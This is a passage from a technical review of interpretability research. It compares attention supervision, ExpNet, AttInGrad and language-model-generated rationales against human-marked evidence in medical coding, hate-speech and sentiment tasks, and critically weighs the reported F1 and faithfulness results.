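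Explaining the trained model with a method that doesn't use attention helps to separate these possibilities. If the model has come to rely on the marked words, those explanations should also agree better with the marks. Edin and colleagues made this comparison over ten training runs. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, reproduce similar results for HateXplain, a dataset of social-media posts with marked evidence of hate speech. Its creators had trained a recurrent network and BERT with a comparable penalty on attention. The table gives token F1:

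| Model | Explanation | Trained without marks | Trained with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical coding, transformer | Attention | 0.366 | 0.422 |
| Medical coding, transformer | Input times gradient | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| Medical coding, transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Hate speech, recurrent network | Attention | 0.369 | 0.506 |
| Hate speech, recurrent network | LIME | 0.386 | 0.407 |
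| Hate speech, BERT | Attention | 0.497 | 0.411 |
| Hate speech, BERT | LIME | 0.468 | 0.452 |

In the two models where the training improved attention explanations, the other explanations barely improved. Edin and colleagues conclude that the method probably improves attention as an explanation more than it improves the model's logic. Gradients are noisy and 181 records is a small sample, so a small improvement in the logic could have gone unnoticed. For BERT, the penalty made even attention agree less with the annotators.

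The training changed the hate-speech models somewhat. LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.308 to 0.343 for the recurrent network and from 0.436 to 0.500 for BERT, which means that removing LIME's top words had a larger effect on the models' predictions. But for BERT those words overlapped slightly less with the human marks than before, so a model can evidently come to depend more on a few words without depending more on the ones people chose.

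Eilertsen and colleagues had much more success with BERT by training a single attention head, using the mean squared difference between its attention and the marks as the penalty. Token F1 rose from 0.497 with ordinary BERT attention to 0.651, and span-level F1 rose from 0.130 to 0.539. Average precision, which needs no cut-off, fell slightly from 0.778 to 0.753, so the ranking of the words did not improve.

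They describe the resulting explanations as more faithful, but their results are mixed. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, while comprehensiveness got worse, from 0.447 to 0.417. Such small differences are also hard to interpret because these are raw scores from two different models.

Eilertsen and colleagues got similar results for both classification and explanation with every head they tried in layers 6 to 11, which they present as a sign of robustness. The similarity also suggests that almost any head can learn to highlight the marked words without much effect on the classification. That is a reason to doubt that the highlighted words explain the classification, since the other 143 heads in BERT can carry information from anywhere in the post.

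*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) compared adding marked passages to the training data with adding extra labelled reports, without a penalty on attention in either case. Both led to similarly high overlap with the human marks for token-level attention, but the marked passages worked better for phrase-level attention. The *MDACE* experiments include no such comparison, although labelled records are far cheaper there than marked ones.

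### ExpNet: a separate explainer

Mihaila's ExpNet leaves the classifier frozen, so it can't change how the model reasons. BERT's classifier reads its result from a special position at the start of the text. In the last layer, each of the 12 heads has one weight for the attention from that position to a word, and another for the attention from the word back to it. These 24 numbers form the vector $v_j$ for token $j$, and ExpNet turns them into a probability that a person would mark the token:

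$$\hat{y}_j = \sigma\bigl(w_2^\top\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 v_j + b_1) + b_2\bigr)$$

The hidden layer has 16 units, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The network has only 417 trainable parameters. It processes each token separately and never receives the word itself, so it can't memorise a list of words such as "superb" and "terrible".

Most words in a text have no mark, and a network could do well on average by predicting "unmarked" everywhere. ExpNet therefore trains with the focal loss,

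$$L_{\text{focal}} = -\alpha_t\,(1-p_t)^2 \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer and $\alpha_t$ is a fixed weight for each class. When $p_t$ is 0.9, the squared factor is 0.01, and when $p_t$ is 0.1, it is 0.81. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens that the network gets wrong.

Mihaila trains ExpNet on two of three tasks and tests it on the third. The tasks are sentiment in film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), grammaticality (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). The next table compares ExpNet with the best of the twelve established methods on each task. GAE, which combines attention with gradients, was the best of these for film reviews. Grad-CAM, which weights the last hidden layer by its gradients, was the best for the other two. The last two columns, calculated from the reported precision and recall, give the number of words each method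 highlighted per word in the reference.

| Test task | ExpNet F1 | Best established method F1 | Words highlighted per marked word, ExpNet | Words highlighted per marked word, established method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.398 ± 0.024 | 0.350 ± 0.030 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Grammaticality | 0.468 ± 0.079 | 0.356 ± 0.056 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Hate speech | 0.473 ± 0.007 | 0.396 ± 0.008 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

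The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They are clearly separate only for hate speech. On the other tasks they overlap, which does not rule out a real difference.

### Where ExpNet's lead comes from

Much of ExpNet's lead may come from the fixed cut-off, $K$, which Mihaila applied only to the established methods. The best established method had higher precision than ExpNet on film reviews (0.391 against 0.285) and hate speech (0.521 against 0.466). It still scored lower overall because it highlighted fewer words and so had lower recall. A looser cut-off might have narrowed the gap.

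On grammaticality, the fixed number of highlighted words, $K = 15$, was far too high. It came from Claude's annotations of the training sentences. The established methods found between 88% and 100% of the marked words, but only about one in five of the words they highlighted were marked, so the test references contain at most about three marked words per sentence on average. If most of the test sentences had 15 words or fewer, highlighting every word would have scored about 0.35, almost the same as Grad-CAM.

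This casts doubt on the 0.387 reported for the random marker, which appeared to beat all twelve methods on this task. When at most about one word in five is marked, random highlighting can't be expected to score above about 0.35. The appendix gives the same 0.387 as the random marker's precision on film reviews, so the score here is probably a mistake.

On AUROC, which needs no cut-off, ExpNet scored highest for film reviews but slightly below some gradient-based methods on the other two tasks. Overall, ExpNet seems to have learned a good rule for how much to highlight, while ranking words about as well as the best unsupervised methods. It also explains 13.9 texts per second, compared with 0.12 for LIME.

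Mihaila describes ExpNet as learning from human annotations, but much of its training material came from Claude. The version tested on hate speech, where its lead was clearest, learned only from 8,397 texts that Claude had annotated. This makes the result more interesting in one respect, because Claude's annotations for two tasks helped predict human annotations on a third. The references for the other two tests are less certain because accounts of how people annotated them conflict.

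ExpNet's lead shows that it imitates annotators better. Mihaila reports F1, precision, recall, AUROC and speed but no measure of faithfulness, so the results don't show whether ExpNet also explains the classifier better. A removal test would have been unusually easy to interpret here, because every method explained the same frozen classifier and so faced the same limits on its scores.

ExpNet's 24 attention values are the same whichever class is being explained, so it would give identical scores for "favourable" and "unfavourable". This matters little for a heat map that shows only which words are relevant, but it would be a serious defect in medical coding, where each code needs its own evidence. Learning from attention also does not require human annotations, since AT2 learns from how the model's output changes when parts of the input are removed.

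### Evidence marked by Gemini

When human marks are scarce, a language model can supply more marks. *X-MuTeST* (2026) trains a hate-speech model's attention first on human marks and then on model-generated targets. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), Li, Schlegel and colleagues use marks from a language model throughout. They gave Gemini 2 Flash hospital records with their billing codes and asked it to list the passages that supported each code. It marked evidence in about 122,000 records, a far larger scale than the human annotation in *MDACE*.

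Li and colleagues used these marks in two ways. The first adds a penalty on the attention of PLM-ICD, an established coding model, much as *MDACE* does but with cross-entropy instead of KL divergence. The second replaces the coding model with a tagger, which labels stretches of text as evidence for particular codes. A document receives the codes for which the tagger finds evidence. They trained the tagger on 5,000 records.

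To test the results, two annotators with medical degrees marked evidence in 150 discharge summaries, with an average of 36 spans per summary. Their annotations can support only rough comparisons, because the two agreed with a token F1 of 0.53 on the sample they both annotated. The attention models highlighted 50 tokens for each code. All these experiments covered the 50 most common codes, and the last column shows the average F1 over those codes.

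| Model | Precision of highlights | Recall of highlights | F1 of highlights | F1 of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, codes only | 0.055 | 0.351 | 0.095 | 0.682 |
| PLM-ICD with Gemini's marks | 0.061 | 0.391 | 0.106 | 0.679 |
| PLM-ICD, codes only (tagger comparison) | 0.047 | 0.282 | 0.081 | 0.611 |
| Tagger trained on Gemini's marks | 0.351 | 0.158 | 0.218 | 0.535 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.230 | 0.406 | 0.294 | not tested |

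The penalty on attention gained only about one point, despite more than 80,000 marked training records. *MDACE* gained seven points from 181 admissions, but this doesn't show that human marks are better, because *MDACE* tuned its threshold on annotated records. The 50 tokens highlighted here were about six times as many as people had marked, so even a perfect ranking would have scored an F1 of only about 0.27.

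The same problem exaggerates the tagger's advantage. It highlighted fewer than half as many tokens as the annotators marked, and it found a smaller share of the marked words than attention did. Its strength is precision, and it also marked complete phrases better than Gemini, with an exact span F1 of 0.265 against 0.182. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemini's marks are inconsistent from one record to the next, and that the tagger learns the pattern those marks share.

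Gemini's marks improved considerably when Li and colleagues added examples from five annotated records to the prompt. For hypertension, token F1 rose from 0.270 to 0.538. Taggers trained on the improved marks did better for three of five common codes and worse for two. These comparisons used as few as 11 test records for a code. Some of Gemini's gain may come from learning how these annotators mark text, such as whether they mark "hypertension" alone or the whole sentence. That is still useful if the aim is to match what clerks expect to see.

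Li and colleagues applied removal tests only to coding models trained on codes alone, so their results don't show whether training on Gemini's marks made any explanation more faithful. The tests do show that an explanation can overlap poorly with human marks and still be informative about the model. In one case study, they describe PLM-ICD's highlights as randomly distributed. Yet when they kept only the 200 tokens with the most attention, 11% to 16% of the text, the precision of the model's top suggestions fell by only 10% for the 50 most common codes and by 25% for the full set. They didn't compare this with keeping 200 random tokens, but random tokens would be unlikely to preserve so much precision.

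The case for the tagger's faithfulness is different, because it can't assign a code without marking a passage for it. A clerk who sees the highlighted passage therefore knows which text triggered the code, though not why the tagger chose that passage. It might have tagged "smoker" because of a year later in the sentence. But the tagger coded less accurately, with an average F1 over the codes of 0.535, against 0.611 for the comparison model. The two were almost equal when every code assignment counted equally, at 0.678 and 0.682, so the loss was concentrated in the less common codes.

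## Can unsupervised methods match supervised ones?

In one medical-coding experiment (Edin et al., EMNLP 2024), a method trained without marked evidence agreed with annotators about as well as attention trained on that evidence. Most of the improvement came from a better explanation technique, and very little came from changes to the model. Applying the same technique to the supervised model leaves it with a small lead that may be due to chance. On several other tasks, training on annotations still clearly helps, mostly because the method learns how much text to highlight.

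### Five ways to train the same model

The model takes a discharge summary of up to 6,000 tokens and returns a probability for every billing code. An explanation scores each token's contribution to one of those codes. Edin and colleagues trained the model in five ways, from ten random starting points each, for 50 models in total. All five versions learned from the same records and codes, but only the supervised version was also trained on evidence spans, through the attention penalty from *MDACE*. A plain version was trained with only the usual penalty for wrong codes.

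The other three versions are meant to be adversarially robust, meaning that small changes a person would ignore should not change the output. Robust image classifiers tend to have more plausible heat maps. Edin and colleagues hoped that robust text models would likewise rely less on irrelevant words, so that their explanations would leave those words out.

Input gradient regularisation penalises sensitivity to the input. For each batch of records, the training program computes the penalty for wrong codes, $L_{\text{codes}}$, and its gradient with respect to the token embeddings. It then adds a small multiple of the gradient's length:

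$$L = L_{\text{codes}}(X) + \lambda_1\,\bigl\|\nabla_X L_{\text{codes}}(X)\bigr\|_2$$

A model that reacts strongly to every word has a long gradient, so the extra term favours models that react to fewer words. One run took about 36 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 8 hours for the plain model.

Projected gradient descent, which took equally long, trains on deliberately difficult inputs. It searches for the noise $\delta^*$ that increases the penalty most, within a limit of 0.00001 on each component of an embedding, and trains on both versions of the text:

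$$L = L_{\text{codes}}(X) + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{codes}}(X + \delta^*)$$

Token masking teaches the model to manage with less text. It starts from two copies of a trained plain model, a teacher $f_t$ that stays fixed and a student $f_s$ that keeps learning. For each batch:

1. Search for a mask $M$ that keeps as little of the input as possible without changing the student's output much. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every component of every token's embedding, where 1 keeps the component and 0 replaces it with the mask token's. With $X_M$ for the masked text, the search minimises $\|M\|_1 + \beta\,\|f_s(X) - f_s(X_M)\|_1$.
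2. Round every value to 0 or 1, which masks about 90% of the input.
3. Update the student to minimise $\|f_s(X) - f_t(X)\|_1 + \lambda_3\,\|f_s(X) - f_s(X_M)\|_1$.

The first term in step 3 keeps the student close to the teacher, and the second rewards the student for giving the same output when most of the text is missing. This adds only about 2.5 hours to the plain model's training.

None of these methods changed coding accuracy much. F1 for the predicted codes was between 0.675 and 0.681 in all five versions, so accuracy can't explain the differences between their explanations.

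### Multiplying two imperfect explanations

Attention and input times gradient both gave high scores to uninformative tokens, but rarely to the same ones. Edin and colleagues therefore multiply the two scores and call the result AttInGrad. For a code with output $f$ and attention $a_i$ on token $i$,

$$\phi_i = a_i\,\left\|X_i \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_i}\right\|_2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the embedding and its gradient component by component. These are invented scores for four tokens of the note about the former smoker:

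| Token | Attention | Input times gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| smoker | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| comma | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 2010 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |

Attention puts the comma first, and the gradient puts "2010" above "Former". The product puts "smoker" first and "Former" second, as an annotator would.

Multiplying the gradient by attention can also hide a real influence. Suppose the model does rely on the year, but its encoder has copied that information to the comma's position. The gradient is then high for "2010" and attention is high for the comma, so the product is low for both tokens, even though each score captures part of the year's influence. Such an explanation would look better to a clerk even though it describes the model less accurately.

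AttInGrad needs only one forward pass and one gradient calculation for each code. On a single run of the plain model, it also agreed with the annotators better than much slower methods, with an F1 of 0.399 against 0.361 for LIME, 0.329 for occlusion and 0.215 for KernelSHAP. However, LIME left fewer explanations empty, 0.3% compared with 2.6% for AttInGrad.

### A near tie

The next table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs on the 61 *MDACE* test records. Comprehensiveness here is the average proportional fall in a code's probability as up to 100 of the highest-ranked tokens are removed. Sufficiency is the average proportional fall when only those tokens are kept.

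| Model | Explanation | Token F1 | Empty explanations | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Attention | 0.366 ± 0.053 | 21.1% ± 3.6 | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 |
| Supervised | Attention | 0.422 ± 0.037 | 13.5% ± 1.9 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.42 ± 0.15 |
| Plain | AttInGrad | 0.415 ± 0.032 | 3.0% ± 1.3 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |
| Gradient regularisation | AttInGrad | 0.412 ± 0.040 | 2.3% ± 0.7 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.05 |
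| Projected gradient descent | AttInGrad | 0.393 ± 0.071 | 2.3% ± 0.9 | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.21 ± 0.05 |
| Token masking | AttInGrad | 0.419 ± 0.034 | 2.8% ± 1.6 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| Supervised | AttInGrad | 0.430 ± 0.019 | 1.2% ± 0.5 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.12 |

Edin and colleagues base their claim on a comparison of an unsupervised combination, token masking with AttInGrad, and the supervised model with attention. The two F1 scores are almost equal (0.419 and 0.422), and the unsupervised combination leaves far fewer explanations empty.

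Almost all of the gain comes from AttInGrad, which raises the plain model's F1 from 0.366 to 0.415 when it replaces attention. Token masking then adds only 0.004. It helps input times gradient slightly more, raising it from 0.316 to 0.331, but projected gradient descent helps neither method. Edin and colleagues also checked whether the robust models spread their attributions over fewer tokens, as they should if they used fewer words, but the result was inconclusive.

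The difference in empty explanations matters less in practice than it appears to, because the test includes codes that the model missed, which a clerk would never see as suggestions. Supervised attention left 33.4% of those without a highlight. For codes that the model found, it left 4.2% empty, compared with 0.3% for token masking with AttInGrad. F1 also remains close for these codes, at 0.452 for supervised attention and 0.443 for token masking with AttInGrad.

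### Is the remaining difference real?

The comparison behind the claim changes both the model and the explanation method. When both models use AttInGrad, the supervised model scores higher than the token-masking model on F1 (0.430 to 0.419) and on the nine other measures of overlap. All ten measures are computed from the same highlights, so they are not independent, but their agreement is a reason to suspect that the supervised model has a small real advantage.

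The runs vary too much to show whether unsupervised methods match supervised ones. The published spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.015 to 0.037 for the difference in F1. To claim equivalence, one should first decide which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. These results would fail with a margin of 0.02. But they make it unlikely that AttInGrad leaves a gap of 0.056, the amount by which training on evidence spans improved attention.

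If a hospital trained one model of each kind and the runs followed a normal distribution, the supervised model would have the higher F1 with AttInGrad about 61% of the time. With attention for both, a supervised model would beat a plain one about 81% of the time. The supervised model is also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.019 compared with 0.034 for token masking.

That interval reflects only variation between training runs. A different set of 61 records could also change the result. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that many of their experiments have low statistical power, but point out that each record has about 14 codes, each with its own evidence. Still, 14 codes from one record help less than 14 separate records would, because they share an author and style. Beckh and colleagues also count only 586 cases in this test set, fewer than ten per record.

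The test set is also unusual because the *MDACE* coders assigned codes afresh, while the models learned mainly from the hospital's codes. Li and colleagues found that the precision of an established coding model's top eight suggestions dropped from 78% on the usual test records to 55% on the *MDACE* records. The models missed the code in more than a third of the 586 cases, and explanations are generally worse for missed codes.

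The unsupervised models do not need the evidence spans for training, so Edin and colleagues could also test them on 242 records. The results were similar, except that attention did substantially better for the gradient-regularised model. They attribute this to luck, because none of that model's ten new runs was unusually bad. A single run with an F1 score 0.2 below the rest lowers the average of ten runs by 0.02, which is nearly twice the supervised model's lead.

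Annotations also helped the unsupervised methods. Edin and colleagues tuned every threshold on annotated records and picked token masking with AttInGrad as their best combination after evaluating all the others, apparently on the same test records. The choice of token masking matters little, because the plain model scores 0.415 without it. The thresholds affect F1 and the rate of empty explanations, but not the ranking of the tokens. On ranking measures, which need no tuned threshold, the combination still matches supervised attention, scoring 0.455 against 0.453 on recall at 5 and 0.378 against 0.373 on average precision.

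### Comparing faithfulness across models

The supervised model with attention scored 0.42 on sufficiency, where lower is better, and token masking with AttInGrad scored 0.18. Edin and colleagues present the lower score as an advantage in faithfulness, but the scores come from different models, whose best and worst possible scores may differ. Dividing each fall in probability by the original probability corrects for a model's confidence but not for differences in those limits.

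In the revised version of the paper, Edin and colleagues question two earlier studies of robust text models because they compare AOPC across models, citing *Normalized AOPC*. They keep their own comparison, although the same objection should apply to it. They do not say so themselves; this is an inference from their later work.

Token masking also has a built-in advantage on this measure. It trains the student to return the same output when mask tokens replace most of the text, which is close to what the sufficiency test checks. That can't be the whole explanation, because gradient regularisation reached 0.17 without training on masked text.

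Comparisons within one model avoid these problems. In these comparisons, AttInGrad beat attention on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all five versions. For the supervised model, comprehensiveness rose from 0.84 to 0.86 and sufficiency, where lower is better, fell from 0.42 to 0.34, so a hospital that has already paid for annotations would also gain by switching from attention to AttInGrad. Plain input times gradient had even better sufficiency, at 0.26, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.76.

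### What the evidence spans repaired

The AttInGrad results also support the earlier hypothesis that training on evidence spans mostly repairs attention as an explanation method. AttInGrad improves F1 by 0.049 on the plain model but only 0.008 on the supervised one, as one would expect if AttInGrad and supervised training correct the same fault.

That fault seems to involve punctuation. In the test records, 32.2% of all tokens contain no letter or digit, compared with only 5.8% of tokens in the evidence spans. Attention often gave such tokens high scores anyway. Edin and colleagues think the encoder stores information about nearby words at these positions and the final attention layer then retrieves it. The usual training penalty doesn't depend on where the encoder stores information, so the location can change from run to run.

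This would explain why attention's F1 varies so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.053 on the plain model compared with 0.012 for input times gradient. It also fits the finding that F1 and comprehensiveness were both lower in runs where more of attention's top five tokens were punctuation. Deleting a comma barely changes the output if the comma's position only held information about "smoker".

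A simple filter tests this idea by setting the scores of all such tokens to zero. It raised attention's F1 on the plain model from 0.365 to 0.402, about two-thirds of the improvement from training on evidence spans, without annotations or retraining. With the same filter, AttInGrad rose from 0.415 to 0.424, so the plain model matched supervised attention without any robustness training. AttInGrad still scored higher than attention after filtering, so it does more than remove punctuation.

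The sufficiency scores fit the hypothesis less well. If the training had only redirected attention, the sufficiency of gradient explanations should have stayed the same, but for input times gradient it worsened from 0.17 to 0.26. The supervised model therefore seems to respond differently to incomplete text, which suggests that the training affected more than the heat map. Because these are raw scores from two models, the change may not mean that the explanations became less faithful.

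### A second analysis of the trained models

Beckh and colleagues independently analysed the models that Edin and colleagues had released, without retraining them. They compared the best supervised run with the best unsupervised one, which used gradient regularisation instead of token masking, and explained both with AttInGrad.

The two models found almost the same number of codes, 374 and 379 of the 586. When Beckh and colleagues sorted the explanations into the match categories described earlier, both models' explanations fell into the same category in 74% of cases, including 49 cases in which both matched the annotation exactly. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because any model can easily find a clear mention of "hypertension".

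The supervised model had more exact matches, fewer empty explanations and fewer complete misses. When only the supervised model matched exactly, the unsupervised one still overlapped with the annotation in all but two cases. It had usually found the right evidence but added a word, left one out, or also highlighted another mention.

The hand check of the complete misses makes the supervised lead even less certain, because a small lead in overlap could easily disappear if highlights with the right meaning counted as correct. Counting them would recover 46% of the supervised model's misses and 53% of the unsupervised model's. Ignoring empty explanations, the supervised model's success rate would rise from roughly 80% to about 89%. If the unsupervised model had overlapped in 78% of cases (an invented figure), its rate would rise to about 90%.

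Picking the best runs probably helped the unsupervised model. In a normal distribution, the best of ten draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For AttInGrad, that would be an F1 of 0.459 with the supervised model and 0.474 with the gradient-regularised one, even though the gradient-regularised model has a lower average. The real gain is likely to be smaller, since a few bad runs account for part of the spread. Beckh and colleagues chose the runs by the quality of their explanations, which a team without annotations couldn't measure by overlap.

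Such a team might instead choose the run with the smallest share of punctuation among its top five tokens. Measuring this share requires no reference, and it was strongly related to F1 across the plain model's runs, though ten runs of one model are weak evidence for a general rule.

Training on marks left some problems unsolved. The models' software split the all-caps word "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" into nine fragments, and neither model highlighted the relevant ones. Models also highlighted drugs as evidence, such as "acyclovir" alongside "shingles". If nobody marked the drug, it counts as an error in an overlap score, even though the highlight may correctly show that the model associates the drug with the disease.

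Beckh and colleagues recommend paying for annotations when a system needs exact matches, and consider them less necessary otherwise. This advice is sensible, but it is based on only one run of each kind of method. A clerk who only needs to find the right line would probably notice little difference between the two.

### Where the match breaks down

Several earlier experiments also compared methods trained with and without marked evidence. The table lists their scores, which can be compared within a row but not between tasks.

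| Task and method | Measure | Trained on marks | Not trained on marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical coding, AttInGrad | Token F1 | 0.430 | 0.419 |
| Medical coding, AttInGrad | Average precision | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| Hate speech, BERT attention | Token F1 | 0.651 | 0.497 |
| Hate speech, BERT attention | Span-level F1 | 0.539 | 0.130 |
| Hate speech, BERT attention | Average precision | 0.753 | 0.778 |
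| Film reviews, *ERASER* selector | Token F1 | 0.285 | 0.322 |
| Film reviews, *ERASER* selector | Span-level F1 | 0.124 | 0.012 |
| Fact-checking, single sentence | Overlap with evidence | 0.851 | 0.737 |

(The medical-coding rows compare the supervised model with token masking. The hate-speech rows compare the single trained attention head of Eilertsen and colleagues with ordinary BERT attention.)

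In the hate-speech and film-review experiments, training on marks helped most with whole phrases. ExpNet beat the unsupervised methods, the opposite of the medical-coding result, but its lead likewise seemed to come from how much text it highlighted. The supervised coding model's extra exact matches fit the same pattern.

Annotations therefore seem to help most with deciding where a highlight should begin and end, which is partly a convention among annotators. A method that uses only the coding model can still rank "peptic" first, but it can't reliably reproduce annotators' choice between marking "peptic" and "peptic ulcer disease", because nothing inside the model determines that choice.

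*MDACE* is an easy test of whether unsupervised methods can find a whole evidence span, because its spans average only about two tokens. Spans in the newer dataset from Li and colleagues average 5.4 tokens, and annotators marked phrases and partial or complete sentences as well as single words. A method that finds the right word but misses the rest of the phrase would lose far more recall on this dataset.

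The fact-checking gap of 0.114 needs another explanation, because a model that selects one sentence doesn't have to decide how much to highlight. The marks taught the model which sentence people would choose, though incomplete annotations may account for part of the gap.

AttInGrad may not work on other models without changes. Edin and colleagues tested one architecture on records from one hospital. Its final attention layer has a single set of weights for each code, whereas the last layer of a typical language model has many attention heads and connections that bypass them. Attention rollout, an established method for combining the weights of all layers, performed very poorly on the coding task, with an F1 of 0.031 for the plain model.

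AT2, which learns how much to rely on each attention head, suits language models that answer from a supplied text. The experiments described earlier did not compare it with a method trained on passages that people had marked, so they don't show which would agree better with annotators.

High agreement would also be a doubtful goal when such a model answers from memory, because a method trained on marked passages would learn to highlight the supporting sentence even if the model had not used it.
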